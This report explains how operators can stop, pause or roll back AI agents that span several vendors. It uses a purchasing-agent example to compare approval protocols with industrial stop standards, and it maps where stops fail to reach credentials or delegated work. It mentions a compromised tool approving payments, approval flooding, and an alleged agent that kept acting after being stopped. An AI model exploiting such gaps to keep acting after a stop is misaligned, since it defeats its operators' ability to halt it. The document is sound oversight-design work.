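# Human override of running AI agents across vendors: emergency stop, graceful pause and forced rollback

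## What is a human override of a running agent?

A human override is a command by which a person stops, pauses or reverses an AI agent while it is running. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, order goods and pay bills, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step. The person with authority over a running agent is its operator. The operator's command is an override signal: it comes from outside the agent and changes the agent's running state whether or not the agent asked for guidance. (At an approval gate, by contrast, the agent itself waits for a person's consent before a given action.)

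An agent is often made up of parts from several companies, which makes it harder to override than a single program on one computer. One company supplies the model, another the software that runs it, and others the tools and other agents it calls. Here, a "vendor" is any company that supplies one of these parts.

### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Developers give it a list of tools, meaning operations that software can perform on request, such as looking up a price, sending an email or paying an invoice. The software around the model is the harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to the company's Claude models, describes the cycle that connects the two:

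1. The harness sends the model the task and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and the details: pay this invoice, this amount, to this supplier.
3. The harness runs the operation.
4. The harness sends the result back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
5. The model replies with a further request and the cycle repeats, until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

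Until software runs the payment, it is only text, no money has moved, and the harness can refuse it. To run it, the harness (or a service acting for it) must present a credential, a key or token that identifies the company to the bank. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists the kinds of credential that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has in mind: API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants (which let one service act on a user's account at another), SSH keys (which open remote computers), and sessions that somebody has already logged in to.

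Some tools run outside the harness's control. Anthropic runs web searches and certain code on its own servers, in a second loop that can complete several operations before the customer's harness receives a reply. The harness cannot refuse operations that have already finished. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, as six cyber security agencies from five countries note in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), and each sub-agent has its own cycle.

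### The purchasing agent

The same guidance describes a scenario in which owners give a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent. An operator would learn of the attack late and then need to act quickly.

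From here on, this report uses a simpler imaginary case. A company uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent runs in vendor A's harness, on vendor A's servers, and staff follow its work in a browser window. Vendor B hosts the language model, which the harness calls over the network. After placing an order, the purchasing agent hands the delivery to vendor C's agent, which books the carriers. The purchasing agent also pays invoices through bank D, using a credential the bank issued to the company. It makes one payment every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour. The path of the task from the company to the purchasing agent and on to vendor C's agent is called a delegation chain.

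One afternoon the operator sees payments going to a supplier that nobody recognises, and closes vendor A's window.

Closing the window does not stop the agent, because the window only displays it and the harness is still running on vendor A's servers. Real products work this way by design. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes coding sessions that keep running after the user closes the laptop, while the credentials for GitHub, the code-hosting service, stay on Anthropic's servers. Tasks in ChatGPT's remote browser also continue after the user leaves the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Those tasks pause when they need information or a confirmation, and at launch they could not sign in to websites or complete payments, which limits the damage an unattended task can do. The design is useful because few people want a long task to stop when their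 laptop battery runs out. But the purchasing agent can make payments, so if the operator needs five minutes to find somebody at vendor A who can help, another 30 payments go out, and vendor C's agent keeps booking lorries.

### Four things to stop

To override a running agent, an operator can target the model's text, the harness process, the agent's credentials and any work it has delegated. Stopping one can leave the other three active.

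Stopping the model's output prevents new tool requests, but a request the harness has already received may still run. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, which documents the company's hosted agent service, a user's interrupt ends a model response in progress immediately but can take longer to apply while tool calls are running. Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, seems to behave the same way. In the forum thread *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a reply apparently from the company's staff explains that the Stop button ends the current turn, but a command already executing can run to its end. The user who opened the thread made the more serious claim that the agent had restarted by itself and committed code. The reply said that the two requests he had listed completed normally, and it asked for a screen recording. The thread is therefore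 decent evidence that a command can keep running after a stop, but weak evidence that the agent restarted itself.

Killing the harness process breaks the cycle until something restarts the process. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an agent split into a session log, a harness and a sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent's code runs). The log sits outside the harness, so if one harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last recorded event. This is useful for long tasks, but in a system that restarts failed harnesses automatically, a killed process looks the same as a crashed one. Unless the operator marks the session itself as stopped, the agent may resume.

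Many frameworks offer a gentler command that cancels the run without stopping the process. According to *Cancelling a Run*, a page in the Agno framework's documentation, the command records a request to cancel, the run ends when the software next checks for one, and an operation in progress may finish.

The credentials remain valid after all of this. In the design that Anthropic's engineers describe, a separate vault holds the tokens for outside services and a proxy fetches them for each call, so the harness never has them. This protects the tokens from malicious code running in the sandbox, but it also means that killing the harness doesn't revoke them. Bank D's credential still works for any person or program that presents it. If the operator instead has the bank cancel the credential and does nothing else, new payments fail whatever vendors A and B do, but the agent keeps running. It can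 still place orders and write to suppliers for goods that the company can no longer pay for.

When someone stops an agent, the work it has delegated is the easiest to forget. Vendor C's agent has its instructions, its own harness and perhaps a different model, and a stop at vendor A reaches it only if somebody has built a connection between them. That connection can be missing even within a single vendor's service. For example, Anthropic's interrupt doesn't end any of the workflow runs that an agent has open. Anthropic recommends that users who want to delete a whole session first send a message asking the agent to stop its runs, or wait until the runs end. Asking the agent is a reasonable first step in ordinary use, but it is a poor basis for an override, which is meant to work without the agent's cooperation.

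The NCSC reached a similar view in interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". Turner reports that, besides stopping the AI process, they may have to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model. These measures would cut the purchasing agent off from bank D and vendor B, but they would not recall the orders that vendor C's agent already has.

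### Emergency stop, graceful pause, forced rollback

"Stop" in everyday speech covers three commands with different aims.

An **emergency stop** ends the agent's ability to act as soon as possible, even if work is lost. For the purchasing agent, this means that no further payments or orders go out, and the operator accepts that a half-finished purchase may be lost. The stop latency is the time from the operator's command to the last action the agent completes. At one payment every 10 seconds, a latency of one minute lets about six more payments through. The tools operators have today are mostly blunt ones borrowed from general computing, such as ending a process, revoking a key, suspending an account or blocking a network connection. Wu notes in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (2026) that ending a process saves no state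 and cannot single out one class of action.

A **graceful pause** halts the agent at a safe point and saves its state so that it can resume. If the agent halts after sending a payment to bank D but before recording the receipt, its record will still show an unpaid invoice when it resumes, and it may well pay a second time. A proper pause lets the current payment finish, records the result and halts before the next one. The system is then in a safe state, meaning that people can leave it halted without causing further harm. Vendors offer something like this inside their own products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says that a user can pause a task, ask for a progress summary, or stop it entirely and receive partial results. Anthropic's hosted service saves the agent's whole sandbox, including files, whenever a session goes idle. This snapshot covers only the vendor's part of the system,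 so it doesn't show which payments bank D has settled since.

A **forced rollback** reverses, as far as possible, the effects of actions already taken, which neither of the other two commands does. Agno's documentation warns that cancelling a run does not roll back external side effects, and a commentary in Gulf News similarly says that halting further changes to business records does not correct those already made. The commentary adds that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so staff must check whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. In the example, the company would try to recall the payments that bank D has not yet settled, ask the suppliers to refund the rest, cancel open orders and send back goods. A refund is a compensation, meaning a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. A rollback normally has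 to follow a stop or a pause, because otherwise the agent keeps making payments while people reverse the earlier ones.

The operator can choose different commands for different parts of the system. An emergency stop is right for payments to an unknown supplier. If a lorry is halfway to the warehouse with frozen food, a graceful pause is better because it lets the lorry arrive.

### No single console

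To give those commands the operator has to reach four companies, each of which controls one part.

| Company | What it can halt | What can continue regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A (harness) | New requests to tools | Payments already with bank D; deliveries already with vendor C |
| Vendor B (model) | The model's replies | Any operation that the harness is already running; vendor C's agent, if it uses another model |
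| Vendor C (delivery agent) | New bookings with carriers | Orders and payments |
| Bank D (payments) | New payments under the company's credential, and perhaps some pending ones | Orders, emails and deliveries |

None of the four sees everything the agent does. Vendor B receives text that mentions invoices but cannot see the account. Bank D sees payments under a valid credential and cannot easily tell which ones the company regrets. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt machines from escalators to AI, describes control shared among many actors as a general feature of agents, and notes that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The division also makes it unclear who should act. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should stop an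 agent that runs inside business software.

A company can reduce the problem by buying the model, the harness and the sandbox from one vendor, because a single interrupt then stops more of the system. It will still have a bank, and probably carriers, that the interrupt doesn't reach. Even the vendor's own systems may not all stop, as shown by the workflow runs that continue after Anthropic's interrupt.

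### Stopping an agent and withdrawing a model

Public debate about an AI "kill switch" is mostly about whether developers can halt their systems, rather than whether operators can override a running agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require the developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to halt them. The operator of a purchasing agent, who buys from one of the developer's customers, would not hold that capability.

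A case from June 2026 shows the difference. Perez recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, with global access restored on 1 July.

Suppose vendor B's model had been one of the two. The purchasing agent and every other agent on that model, including those doing useful work, would have stopped choosing new actions, and nobody would have chosen a safe point for them to halt. The payments already with bank D would still have gone through, and vendor C's agent would have carried on if it used a different model. For the company, a withdrawal is therefore far broader than an override but less complete. It also may not reach every copy of a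 model, because a provider's control over its own service does not extend to versions that others run independently, as the Gulf News commentary notes. Jason Rebholz, who heads a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is close to impossible today and likened it to shutting down the internet worldwide.

Withdrawal is useful when the danger lies in the model itself, because stopping agents one at a time would be hopeless and only the developer or a government can act on the scale required. But an operator with one misbehaving agent that sends a payment every 10 seconds needs a command that acts on that agent's harness, credentials and delegated work without affecting anyone else's agents.

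## How does asking for approval differ from overriding?

Suppose the company had put an approval gate on payments to new suppliers, so that the harness or bank D held each one until a manager answered. Approvals and overrides work in nearly opposite ways, though people often call both "human oversight".

| | Approval request | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The agent, or software that holds one of its actions | The operator |
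| When | Before a particular action | At any time, including halfway through an action |
| What the agent does meanwhile | Waits, at least with that action | Keeps working until the command takes effect |
| What silence means | "No", if the designers so choose | The agent carries on |
| The failure that matters most | A mistaken or careless "yes" | A command that arrives late or never |

If the manager is at lunch, the payment waits and a supplier gets its money late. If the operator's stop never reaches vendor A's harness, the agent keeps paying, possibly while the operator believes that it has halted. Designers can therefore make a gate safe by treating no answer as a refusal, whereas an override depends on a connection that works at the moment of trouble. (A lease, meaning permission to act that lapses unless somebody renews it, gives overrides some of the same protection.)

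A gate also brings the problem to the manager's attention, because the request includes the supplier's name and the amount. The operator has to notice the odd payments unprompted, but can act on things that nobody thought to ask about, while a gate works only at its own point and for reasons its designers foresaw. Wu uses "intervention and control" for mechanisms that let people or software constrain, correct and terminate agents "at any point, for any reason".

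Approval gates and overrides also need different tests. A company can test a gate by slipping some bad requests in among the good ones and counting how many the manager approves. For an override, it has to send the command and measure the stop latency.

### CHEQ: a person confirms one action

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, proposed a protocol for confirming an agent's actions one at a time. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Their examples are a traveller who wants an economy seat, says "go ahead and book it" and gets business class, and a bank customer whose agent invents an account number. For the purchasing agent, CHEQ would work like this:

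1. The harness sends the payment request to bank D.
2. The bank recognises that the request comes from an agent and checks a policy that the company or the bank set beforehand. If the policy demands confirmation, the bank holds the payment and replies with three web addresses: one for a confirmation server, one for the pending payment and one for the eventual result.
3. The harness keeps the result address and passes the set on to the manager's browser.
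4. The browser opens the confirmation server, which the manager and the bank both trust. Once the manager has logged in, the server fetches a signed description of the payment from the bank, with the exact values and a plain explanation.
5. The manager accepts or rejects. The server adds its own signature to an acceptance before returning it to the bank.
6. The harness, which has been checking the result address, collects the outcome and gives it to the model.

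The manager confirms on a page the model cannot access, so if the model generates a false account number, it cannot change how that number appears to the manager. The bank can also collect the account details on its own page, so that the model never receives them.

None of this helps an operator who wants to stop the whole agent. While the manager considers one payment, the protocol doesn't prevent the agent from requesting others, and it has no message for withdrawing an acceptance. It also sets no time limit for an answer. The bank would presumably not make an unconfirmed payment, but a manager clearing a backlog on Monday might still approve Friday's request for a payment that a colleague has since made by hand. The draft by Rosenberg and colleagues expired in April 2026 with its detailed specification still unwritten, so CHEQ itself may never address these gaps.

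### HEM: the session waits for a decision

Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, goes further and freezes the agent's session while a person decides. HEM is also an Internet-Draft, and its latest version dates from September 2026. It relies on a controller, software that stands between the agent and the records it can change. The controller is an enforcement point, meaning a component that can block the agent's actions without the agent's cooperation. An escalation has five steps:

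1. A trigger fires. Sato defines ten kinds. For example, company policy may demand a person's judgement, the agent may declare that it needs help, its budget may run out, or a monitored value may cross a threshold.
2. The controller puts the session into a pending state and refuses every change the agent attempts. The agent can still read records and make plans.
3. The controller sends a signed request to the first person on an ordered list.
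4. That person returns a signed decision.
5. The controller carries out the decision. Unless the person has ended the session or asked for more time, the agent can then continue.

Sato contrasts HEM with CHEQ by describing confirmation in CHEQ as the agent's choice, but in CHEQ's own design the bank's policy decides whether confirmation is needed, and the agent cannot get the payment through without it. A better contrast is that CHEQ holds one action while HEM holds the session. However, Sato also treats the pending state of each governed object (such as a booking or an order) as independent, so it isn't clear whether a question about one invoice would hold up the rest.

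The person can give any of six decisions. (An earlier version counted five, a slip that Sato has since corrected.)

| Decision | What the controller does | Use as an override |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Runs the held action if policy permits it | None |
| Approve with constraints | Does the same under extra conditions | Narrows the held action |
| Redirect | Blocks the held action and allows a named substitute, if policy permits it | Corrects one action |
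| Terminate | Revokes the agent's authorisation and closes the session | Emergency stop |
| Defer | Extends the wait | Prolongs the freeze |
| Approve with payment | Adds to the agent's budget | None |

Terminate is the clearest override. In Sato's design, the controller first revokes the token that authorises the agent, and the revocation must reach every service that relies on the token before any further call goes through. If no other session is working on the same mission, the controller also starts revoking related authorisations. It then confirms the decision and moves the record the agent was working on into a predefined end state. This sequence deals with the credentials that survive when an operator only kills a process. Redirect is also an override, though a smaller one, because the original action must not run.

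But an operator can use both decisions only to respond to a pending escalation. The controller opens the pending state and rejects any decision that doesn't match a pending escalation, so an operator who spots the unknown supplier while nothing is pending can't use either one. Somebody could suspend the agent's mission, which triggers an escalation. Sato also lets implementers add their own triggers, so a company could use one to make a stop button, but it would have to build the button itself.

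HEM's rules also make more sense for a frozen agent than for a running one. The controller rejects a Terminate decision that lacks a written safety reason. Taking a minute to write that reason does no harm while the session is frozen, but if an operator had to write it before stopping the running purchasing agent, the agent would make six more payments in that minute.

None of the six decisions is a simple refusal. Sato provides a "deny" for two kinds of check before an action, but notes that its status is unsettled. In other escalations, a person who only wants to refuse a payment must name a substitute, end the session or let the time run out.

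Each person on the list has at least 60 seconds to answer, and the company must decide in advance what happens if they don't. Normally the request passes to the next person. In the June 2026 version, Sato specified that if nobody answers, the controller either suspends the work, which is the default, or terminates the session. If three people in a row don't answer, at least three minutes pass. Freezing a purchasing agent for three minutes prevents the 18 payments it would otherwise make in that time.

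With one timeout setting, the controller automatically approves an action if nobody responds in time. Sato bars this for high-value actions and for requests that company policy has sent to a person, and any other action must still pass a policy check. With those limits, the setting may be tolerable for minor alerts, but it only delays an action briefly instead of holding it until a person approves.

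HEM's largest gap for agents that span several companies is at the boundaries between them. The pending state can spread within one controller's domain, but Sato leaves open how it would reach an agent in another organisation's domain. The candidate solution is for the first controller to send a standard security message to the second, which would then continue the escalation. The September version still lists the problem as open, and for now a freeze at vendor A would not reach vendor C's agent.

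### Requests go up the chain, overrides go down

Two protocols that connect agents to other companies' systems offer ways to ask a person a question. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to one another. Through a feature of MCP called elicitation, the server that provides a tool can ask the user for information partway through an operation, using the user's own application. In A2A, an agent can mark a task as "input-required" and wait for an answer from whoever assigned it. Rosenberg and colleagues meant CHEQ to work within both protocols, although for MCP this would require an extension to elicitation.

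Vendor C's agent could use A2A to ask whether a Saturday delivery is worth the surcharge. The question is easy to route because Vendor C's agent knows who gave it the task, and the purchasing agent passes the question on to the operator while the task waits. An override must go the other way along the delegation chain, to agents that haven't asked anything, so its sender must know which agents hold the work. The operator can't cancel work by answering a question if no agent has asked one, but both protocols have separate messages for cancellation.

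The word "override" can mislead. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a shared workspace in which people and agents assign tasks, review drafts and hand over work, with every step recorded in a permanent log. In one example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a refund credit above a policy threshold. A reviewer rewords the reply, changes the amount and records the reason, and a second reviewer approves the result before another agent issues the credit. CHAP calls this kind of human edit an override, but it is closer to an approval than to stopping an agent that is already paying, because it changes a draft before any credit is issued.

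CHAP improves on simpler gates by recording why a reviewer made no decision. Reviewers who think they should not decide can formally abstain, and the log separates this from a timeout or a failure. With the purchasing agent, the company could then see whether a held payment needs a more senior manager or just a reminder. CHAP's events also include pause, resume and rollback, though Shahid and colleagues call the protocol a draft, ready for experiments and early pilots.

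Many approvals use no common format. *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes approval steps that are a button in a chat tool or a flag inside one vendor's platform. These approvals usually can't be verified afterwards, and in many designs the service that requested an approval could also forge it and let a payment through.

### Approval fatigue

Even a genuine approval means little if the person has stopped reading the requests. Sato illustrates this with a procurement agent that sends 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the manager is spending under three seconds on each decision, down from 45. The controller then blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute rest. The scenario is an illustration, not a measurement, but the problem is plausible to anyone who has clicked through a long series of identical dialogue boxes.

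HEM detects fatigue with a readiness score, a weighted average of five measures that each run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). With the default weights:

readiness = 0.25 × response speed + 0.20 × variety of decisions + 0.20 × written reasons + 0.20 × session length + 0.15 × emotional state

The controller intervenes if the score falls below 0.40 and another warning sign appears, such as three consecutive approvals that each took under ten seconds.

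A manager who approves everything in under three seconds without giving reasons, but who started recently and shows no strain, scores 0 on the first three measures and 1 on the other two. The overall score is 0.35, so the controller steps in. If the manager pastes the same sentence as a reason every time, the score rises to 0.55 and the controller does nothing until late in the session, because Sato forbids it to judge the quality of the reasons. The opposite error is also possible, because a careful manager with forty valid invoices will approve all forty in a row and lose marks for variety.

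An attacker could exploit the forced rest by flooding the manager with trivial requests to block approvals that matter. To guard against this, Sato's controller raises an alert instead of enforcing the rest if more than 40% of the requests behind a low score come from one agent session within 15 minutes. But in the procurement scenario, a single agent sends all the requests. If it sends them quickly enough in one session, the controller would raise an alert and not enforce the rest that the scenario is meant to illustrate.

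The rest period blocks only approvals, so a tired manager can still terminate a session that is waiting for a decision. This is sensible because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken payment.

### Can good approval gates make overrides unnecessary?

An operator can halt an agent by refusing approval if every consequential action requires it and reviewers can keep up. The purchasing agent makes 360 payments an hour, which would take four and a half hours to review at 45 seconds each. The company will therefore probably require approval for only some of them, and the rest will continue even if the manager rejects every request.

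A harder case is one where the manager does review every request properly. Suppose the agent asks to order £2,000 of packaging from an established supplier. The request is accurate, the price is fair and the manager approves it. Over a week the manager approves 40 such orders, committing the company to spend £80,000 on packaging when it needed only £8,000 worth. Each approval was reasonable on its own, but the harm came from the total, which none of the requests showed.

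When the warehouse calls to ask what is going on, the manager can refuse the 41st order, but that doesn't affect the earlier ones. Some payments have yet to leave the bank, and vendor C's agent is still booking deliveries. The manager can't withdraw the earlier approvals through the approval channel either. CHEQ has no message for withdrawing an approval, and in HEM the controller rejects a second decision on an escalation that somebody has already resolved. The operator needs an override to pause the agent, intervene in the delegated work and cancel the open orders.

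A better-designed gate would have added up the orders. With a weekly limit of £10,000 on packaging, the sixth order would have needed a decision about the total, and HEM's threshold and budget triggers could support such a rule. Companies should set limits like this, but somebody has to choose in advance which total to watch, and an agent that spreads its orders across ten suppliers and several product categories may stay below every limit. Sato lists a version of this problem as unsolved: HEM has no method yet for recognising a prohibited pattern before any single observation crosses a threshold.

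New information can also make an earlier approval wrong. A manager may approve a payment at nine, with good reason given the facts available, and learn at noon that the supplier is a fraud. A better review would not have helped, and if the payment is still in a queue, the company needs a way to stop it.

Good approval gates make overrides rarer but not unnecessary. An override is also a poor substitute for a gate on a single large transfer that the bank cannot recall, because the operator would learn of the transfer only after the money had gone.

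## What should an emergency stop and a graceful pause do?

The operator of the purchasing agent needs an emergency stop button and a graceful pause button. Neither can take effect instantly. When the operator presses one, the model may be halfway through a reply, bank D may be processing a payment, and vendor C's agent may be about to book a lorry. Designers have to decide in advance what happens to the reply, the payment and the booking, because the operator won't have time to decide.

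### Six states

The two buttons are easiest to specify as a state machine, which is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the commands that move it between them. An agent needs six states:

- A pause command moves the agent from running to pausing. Once it has reached a safe point and saved its state, it is paused.
- A resume command moves it from paused to resuming. The harness checks whether the saved state still matches the world, and then the agent is running again.
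- An emergency stop moves it from any of those states to stopping, and then to stopped.

To restart a stopped agent, someone with the authority to do so has to clear the stop first and then start the agent in a separate step.

| | Pausing, then paused | Resuming | Stopping, then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call in progress | Let it finish and save the reply, but don't act on it | Ask again if the facts have changed | Cut it off and discard the reply |
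| Tool call in progress | Let it finish and record the result | Look up any missing result | Cancel it if the tool allows, otherwise record the outcome as unknown |
| Queued work | Keep it, start nothing | Recheck each item before release | Start nothing, keep the list for investigators |
| Credentials | Keep them, but suspend their use | Reactivate them, or replace expired ones | Revoke them |
| Locks | Finish the change, then release | Take the lock again and reread the record | Keep the lock until somebody has checked the record |
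| Delegated tasks | Pass on the pause and save a list of the tasks | Ask each recipient for the current status | Pass on the stop, and assume that the work continues until the recipient confirms |

The tool call causes the most trouble. Bank D may accept a payment just before the harness times out. A timeout therefore doesn't show whether the payment went through, and the harness must not record it as failed.

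An emergency stop should leave the agent's locks in place, with a named person or a clean-up program responsible for checking each locked record and then releasing the lock. A lock is a temporary claim on a record that keeps others from changing it. Suppose the agent has locked the packaging budget and is stopped while moving money between two lines. If the stop releases the lock at once, a colleague may work from a half-changed budget. If nothing ever releases it, the colleague can't work on the budget at all.

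A pause may also never finish, for example because bank D doesn't answer. So it needs a deadline, perhaps 60 seconds, after which the operator chooses between waiting longer and an emergency stop. Until the agent has halted, the screen should show "pausing", because a payment may still go through.

### Cutting the power

Makers of factory machinery face similar questions. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The machine column below follows the definitions in Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*. The last column shows one way to apply them to the purchasing agent.

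| Category | A machine | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Revoke the credentials, block network access and kill the harness, whatever is in progress |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Refuse new actions, let the current one finish and record it, then do all of the above |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Halt at a safe point, with the harness and the credentials ready for use |

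A graceful pause resembles category 2. An emergency stop can be category 0 or 1, so it need not be abrupt. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's guide, categories 0 and 1 are allowed when there is danger, but category 2 is not. The likely reason is that a machine with its power on can start moving again through a fault or a mistaken command. The EU's Machinery Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, permits a stop that leaves the power on for operational reasons, but requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stopped condition. For a paused agent, the equivalent would be an enforcement point that keeps refusing its actions and alerts the operator if it attempts any.

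The analogy has limits. A motor without power slows down and stops, but a payment that bank D has accepted still goes through in full, and an order dated for next week still takes effect then. Cutting the power also works on a machine because one switch can interrupt the supply its moving parts depend on, whereas the purchasing agent acts through credentials at several companies, and vendor C's agent has its own. The Machinery Regulation addresses the equivalent problem on a production line by requiring that, if machines are designed to work together, the stop controls can also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Unlike a production line, though, the combined system of vendors A, B and C and bank D has no overall designer.

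Category 2 is the worst fit. A crane may need power to hold a load in the air, but an agent can stay paused without any credentials. The company can suspend the bank credential throughout a pause with little downside, which makes the pause much safer than a category 2 stop. It would need to keep a credential active only for work that needs upkeep, such as renewing a reservation on scarce stock.

### When an abrupt stop does more harm

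Suppose the agent is moving the company to a new packaging supplier. It cancels the standing order with the old supplier and, 20 seconds later, places the first order with the new one. A category 0 stop between those two steps would leave the company with no packaging on order, and perhaps nobody would notice until the warehouse ran out. A category 1 stop would let the agent place the new order before halting.

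If payments to the unknown supplier continued during those 20 seconds, two more would go out. The designers can prevent this by stopping payments immediately and giving only the change of supplier time to finish.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers emergency stops on machines. The stop must halt dangerous operations without creating additional hazards, which may require a planned shutdown sequence. Some equipment may have to stay on. ISO gives the examples of brakes and magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece with a magnet and may drop it if the power fails.

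Several of ISO's other rules carry over to agents:

- A single human action must trigger the stop. This rules out a form that the operator has to fill in first.
- The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, but without impairing other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. For the purchasing agent, the logs and fraud alerts have to keep running. So does the staff's own access to the bank: if staff and agent share one credential, revoking it may prevent staff from recalling pending payments.
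- The stop must last until a person resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. A harness that restarts automatically after a crash would break this rule unless it checked for a stop first.
- The person who presses the button must not have to consider the effects first.

The last rule is the hardest for an agent to meet. The operator of the purchasing agent would have to wonder about half-finished orders and lorries on the road, and may hesitate. People can fail to act even when the decision is simple. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez also notes that stopping an escalator immediately can injure riders.

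Designers must think through the effects of a stop beforehand if the operator shouldn't have to. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that such provisions rarely specify what counts as one. A general definition wouldn't help the purchasing agent much, because what is safe depends on the task. For example, it is safe to leave a payment unsent for a week, but not to leave a cancelled order without a replacement for that long. It is more practical for designers to go through each of the agent's tasks, mark the steps that must not be separated, and limit how long the stop will wait for those steps to finish.

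### Hold, suspend, stop and abort

The three categories describe how a machine comes to rest. PackML, a standard set of states for packaging machines, covers why it stopped and what should start it again, which the categories don't. It also addresses the problem of multiple vendors, since a packaging line may combine equipment from many manufacturers. ISA's *Machine and Unit States* (2015), the technical report that contains PackML, lists a common "look and feel" across a plant floor among its main goals. The standard is still in use, and Food Engineering's *Do Your Packaging Machines Speak the Same Language?* reports a 2022 revision with a new state diagram.

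The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, has defined the 2015 states in a form that software can use. *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* defines hold and suspend, *6.3.7 PackMLMachineStateMachineType* defines stop, and *6.3.6 PackMLBaseStateMachineType* defines abort.

| Command | Typical cause | Condition at rest | What restarts the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
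| Hold | A problem inside the machine, such as low materials | Paused, makes no product | The problem clears, or an operator ends the hold |
| Suspend | A problem elsewhere on the line, such as a blockage downstream | Paused, makes no product | The line clears, usually without an operator |
| Stop | A stop command | Powered and stationary, with communications working | A reset, then a start command |
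| Abort | A fault or an abort command | Halted after a rapid stop, with the fault information saved | A person corrects the fault and clears it, then a reset and a start command |

A single "pause" for agents would not distinguish between hold and suspend. If bank D's payment service goes down, the purchasing agent should wait and resume by itself when the service returns. If the operator pauses the agent because of strange payments, it must wait for a person.

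The two can also overlap. Suppose bank D goes down at 14:00 and the agent suspends itself. At 14:10 the operator notices the unknown supplier and wants to keep the agent halted. Under the 2015 standard, a machine can't go from suspended to held, so an agent built the same way could start paying again as soon as the bank recovers, unless the operator used a full stop. The OPC Foundation has added this transition as an extension, and agent designers should include it from the start.

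PackML also keeps the emergency stop separate from the software that tracks the machine's state. Pressing the emergency stop both stops the machine through its safety system and signals the software to enter the abort state. Likewise, revoking the purchasing agent's bank credential should not depend on the harness, which may have crashed.

### Saving enough to resume

When a packaging machine halts, the half-filled carton stays on the belt. An agent's half-finished work exists only as data, so somebody has to save it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's working state from which it can continue. For the purchasing agent, it should contain:

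- the conversation with the model and the results of completed tool calls;
- the queue of unpaid invoices;
- every request that has gone out without an answer, with its reference number;
- the tasks that vendor C's agent holds;
- the versions of the model, the tools and the company's rules.

The checkpoint should not contain the credentials themselves, because anyone who stole it could use them. The harness can fetch them again when it resumes.

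For example, in LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, developers build an agent as a graph of nodes, each a piece of code. LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds called supersteps. A component called a checkpointer saves the state under an identifier, and a later run with the same identifier continues from that state.

LangGraph offers two ways to pause a run. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes a function that developers place inside a node. When the code reaches it, LangGraph saves the state and waits indefinitely for an answer. This suits approval gates, but an operator can't trigger it whenever they want. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes a "drain" command, available in version 1.2 and later. A program outside the graph can send it at any time, and LangGraph then finishes the current superstep, saves a checkpoint and halts the run.

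A drain is a graceful pause, not an emergency stop, because it never interrupts a running node. Even a node retrying a failed call continues until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. If a drain command arrives just as a node starts paying 20 invoices at 10 seconds each, the run takes 200 seconds to pause and all 20 payments go out. If each payment has its own superstep, the run pauses within about 10 seconds. Developers can also have the node check for a drain request between payments. For a firm time limit, LangChain recommends combining the drain with a timeout that cancels whatever is still running.

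Resuming a paused agent can repeat actions it has already taken. LangGraph restarts from an earlier point, typically the beginning of the node, rather than the line of code where the agent halted. If a node pays a deposit and then asks a manager to approve the balance, the deposit code runs again after the manager answers. To prevent a second payment, developers can wrap the payment in what LangChain calls a task. LangGraph stores the result of a completed task and reuses it when the agent resumes.

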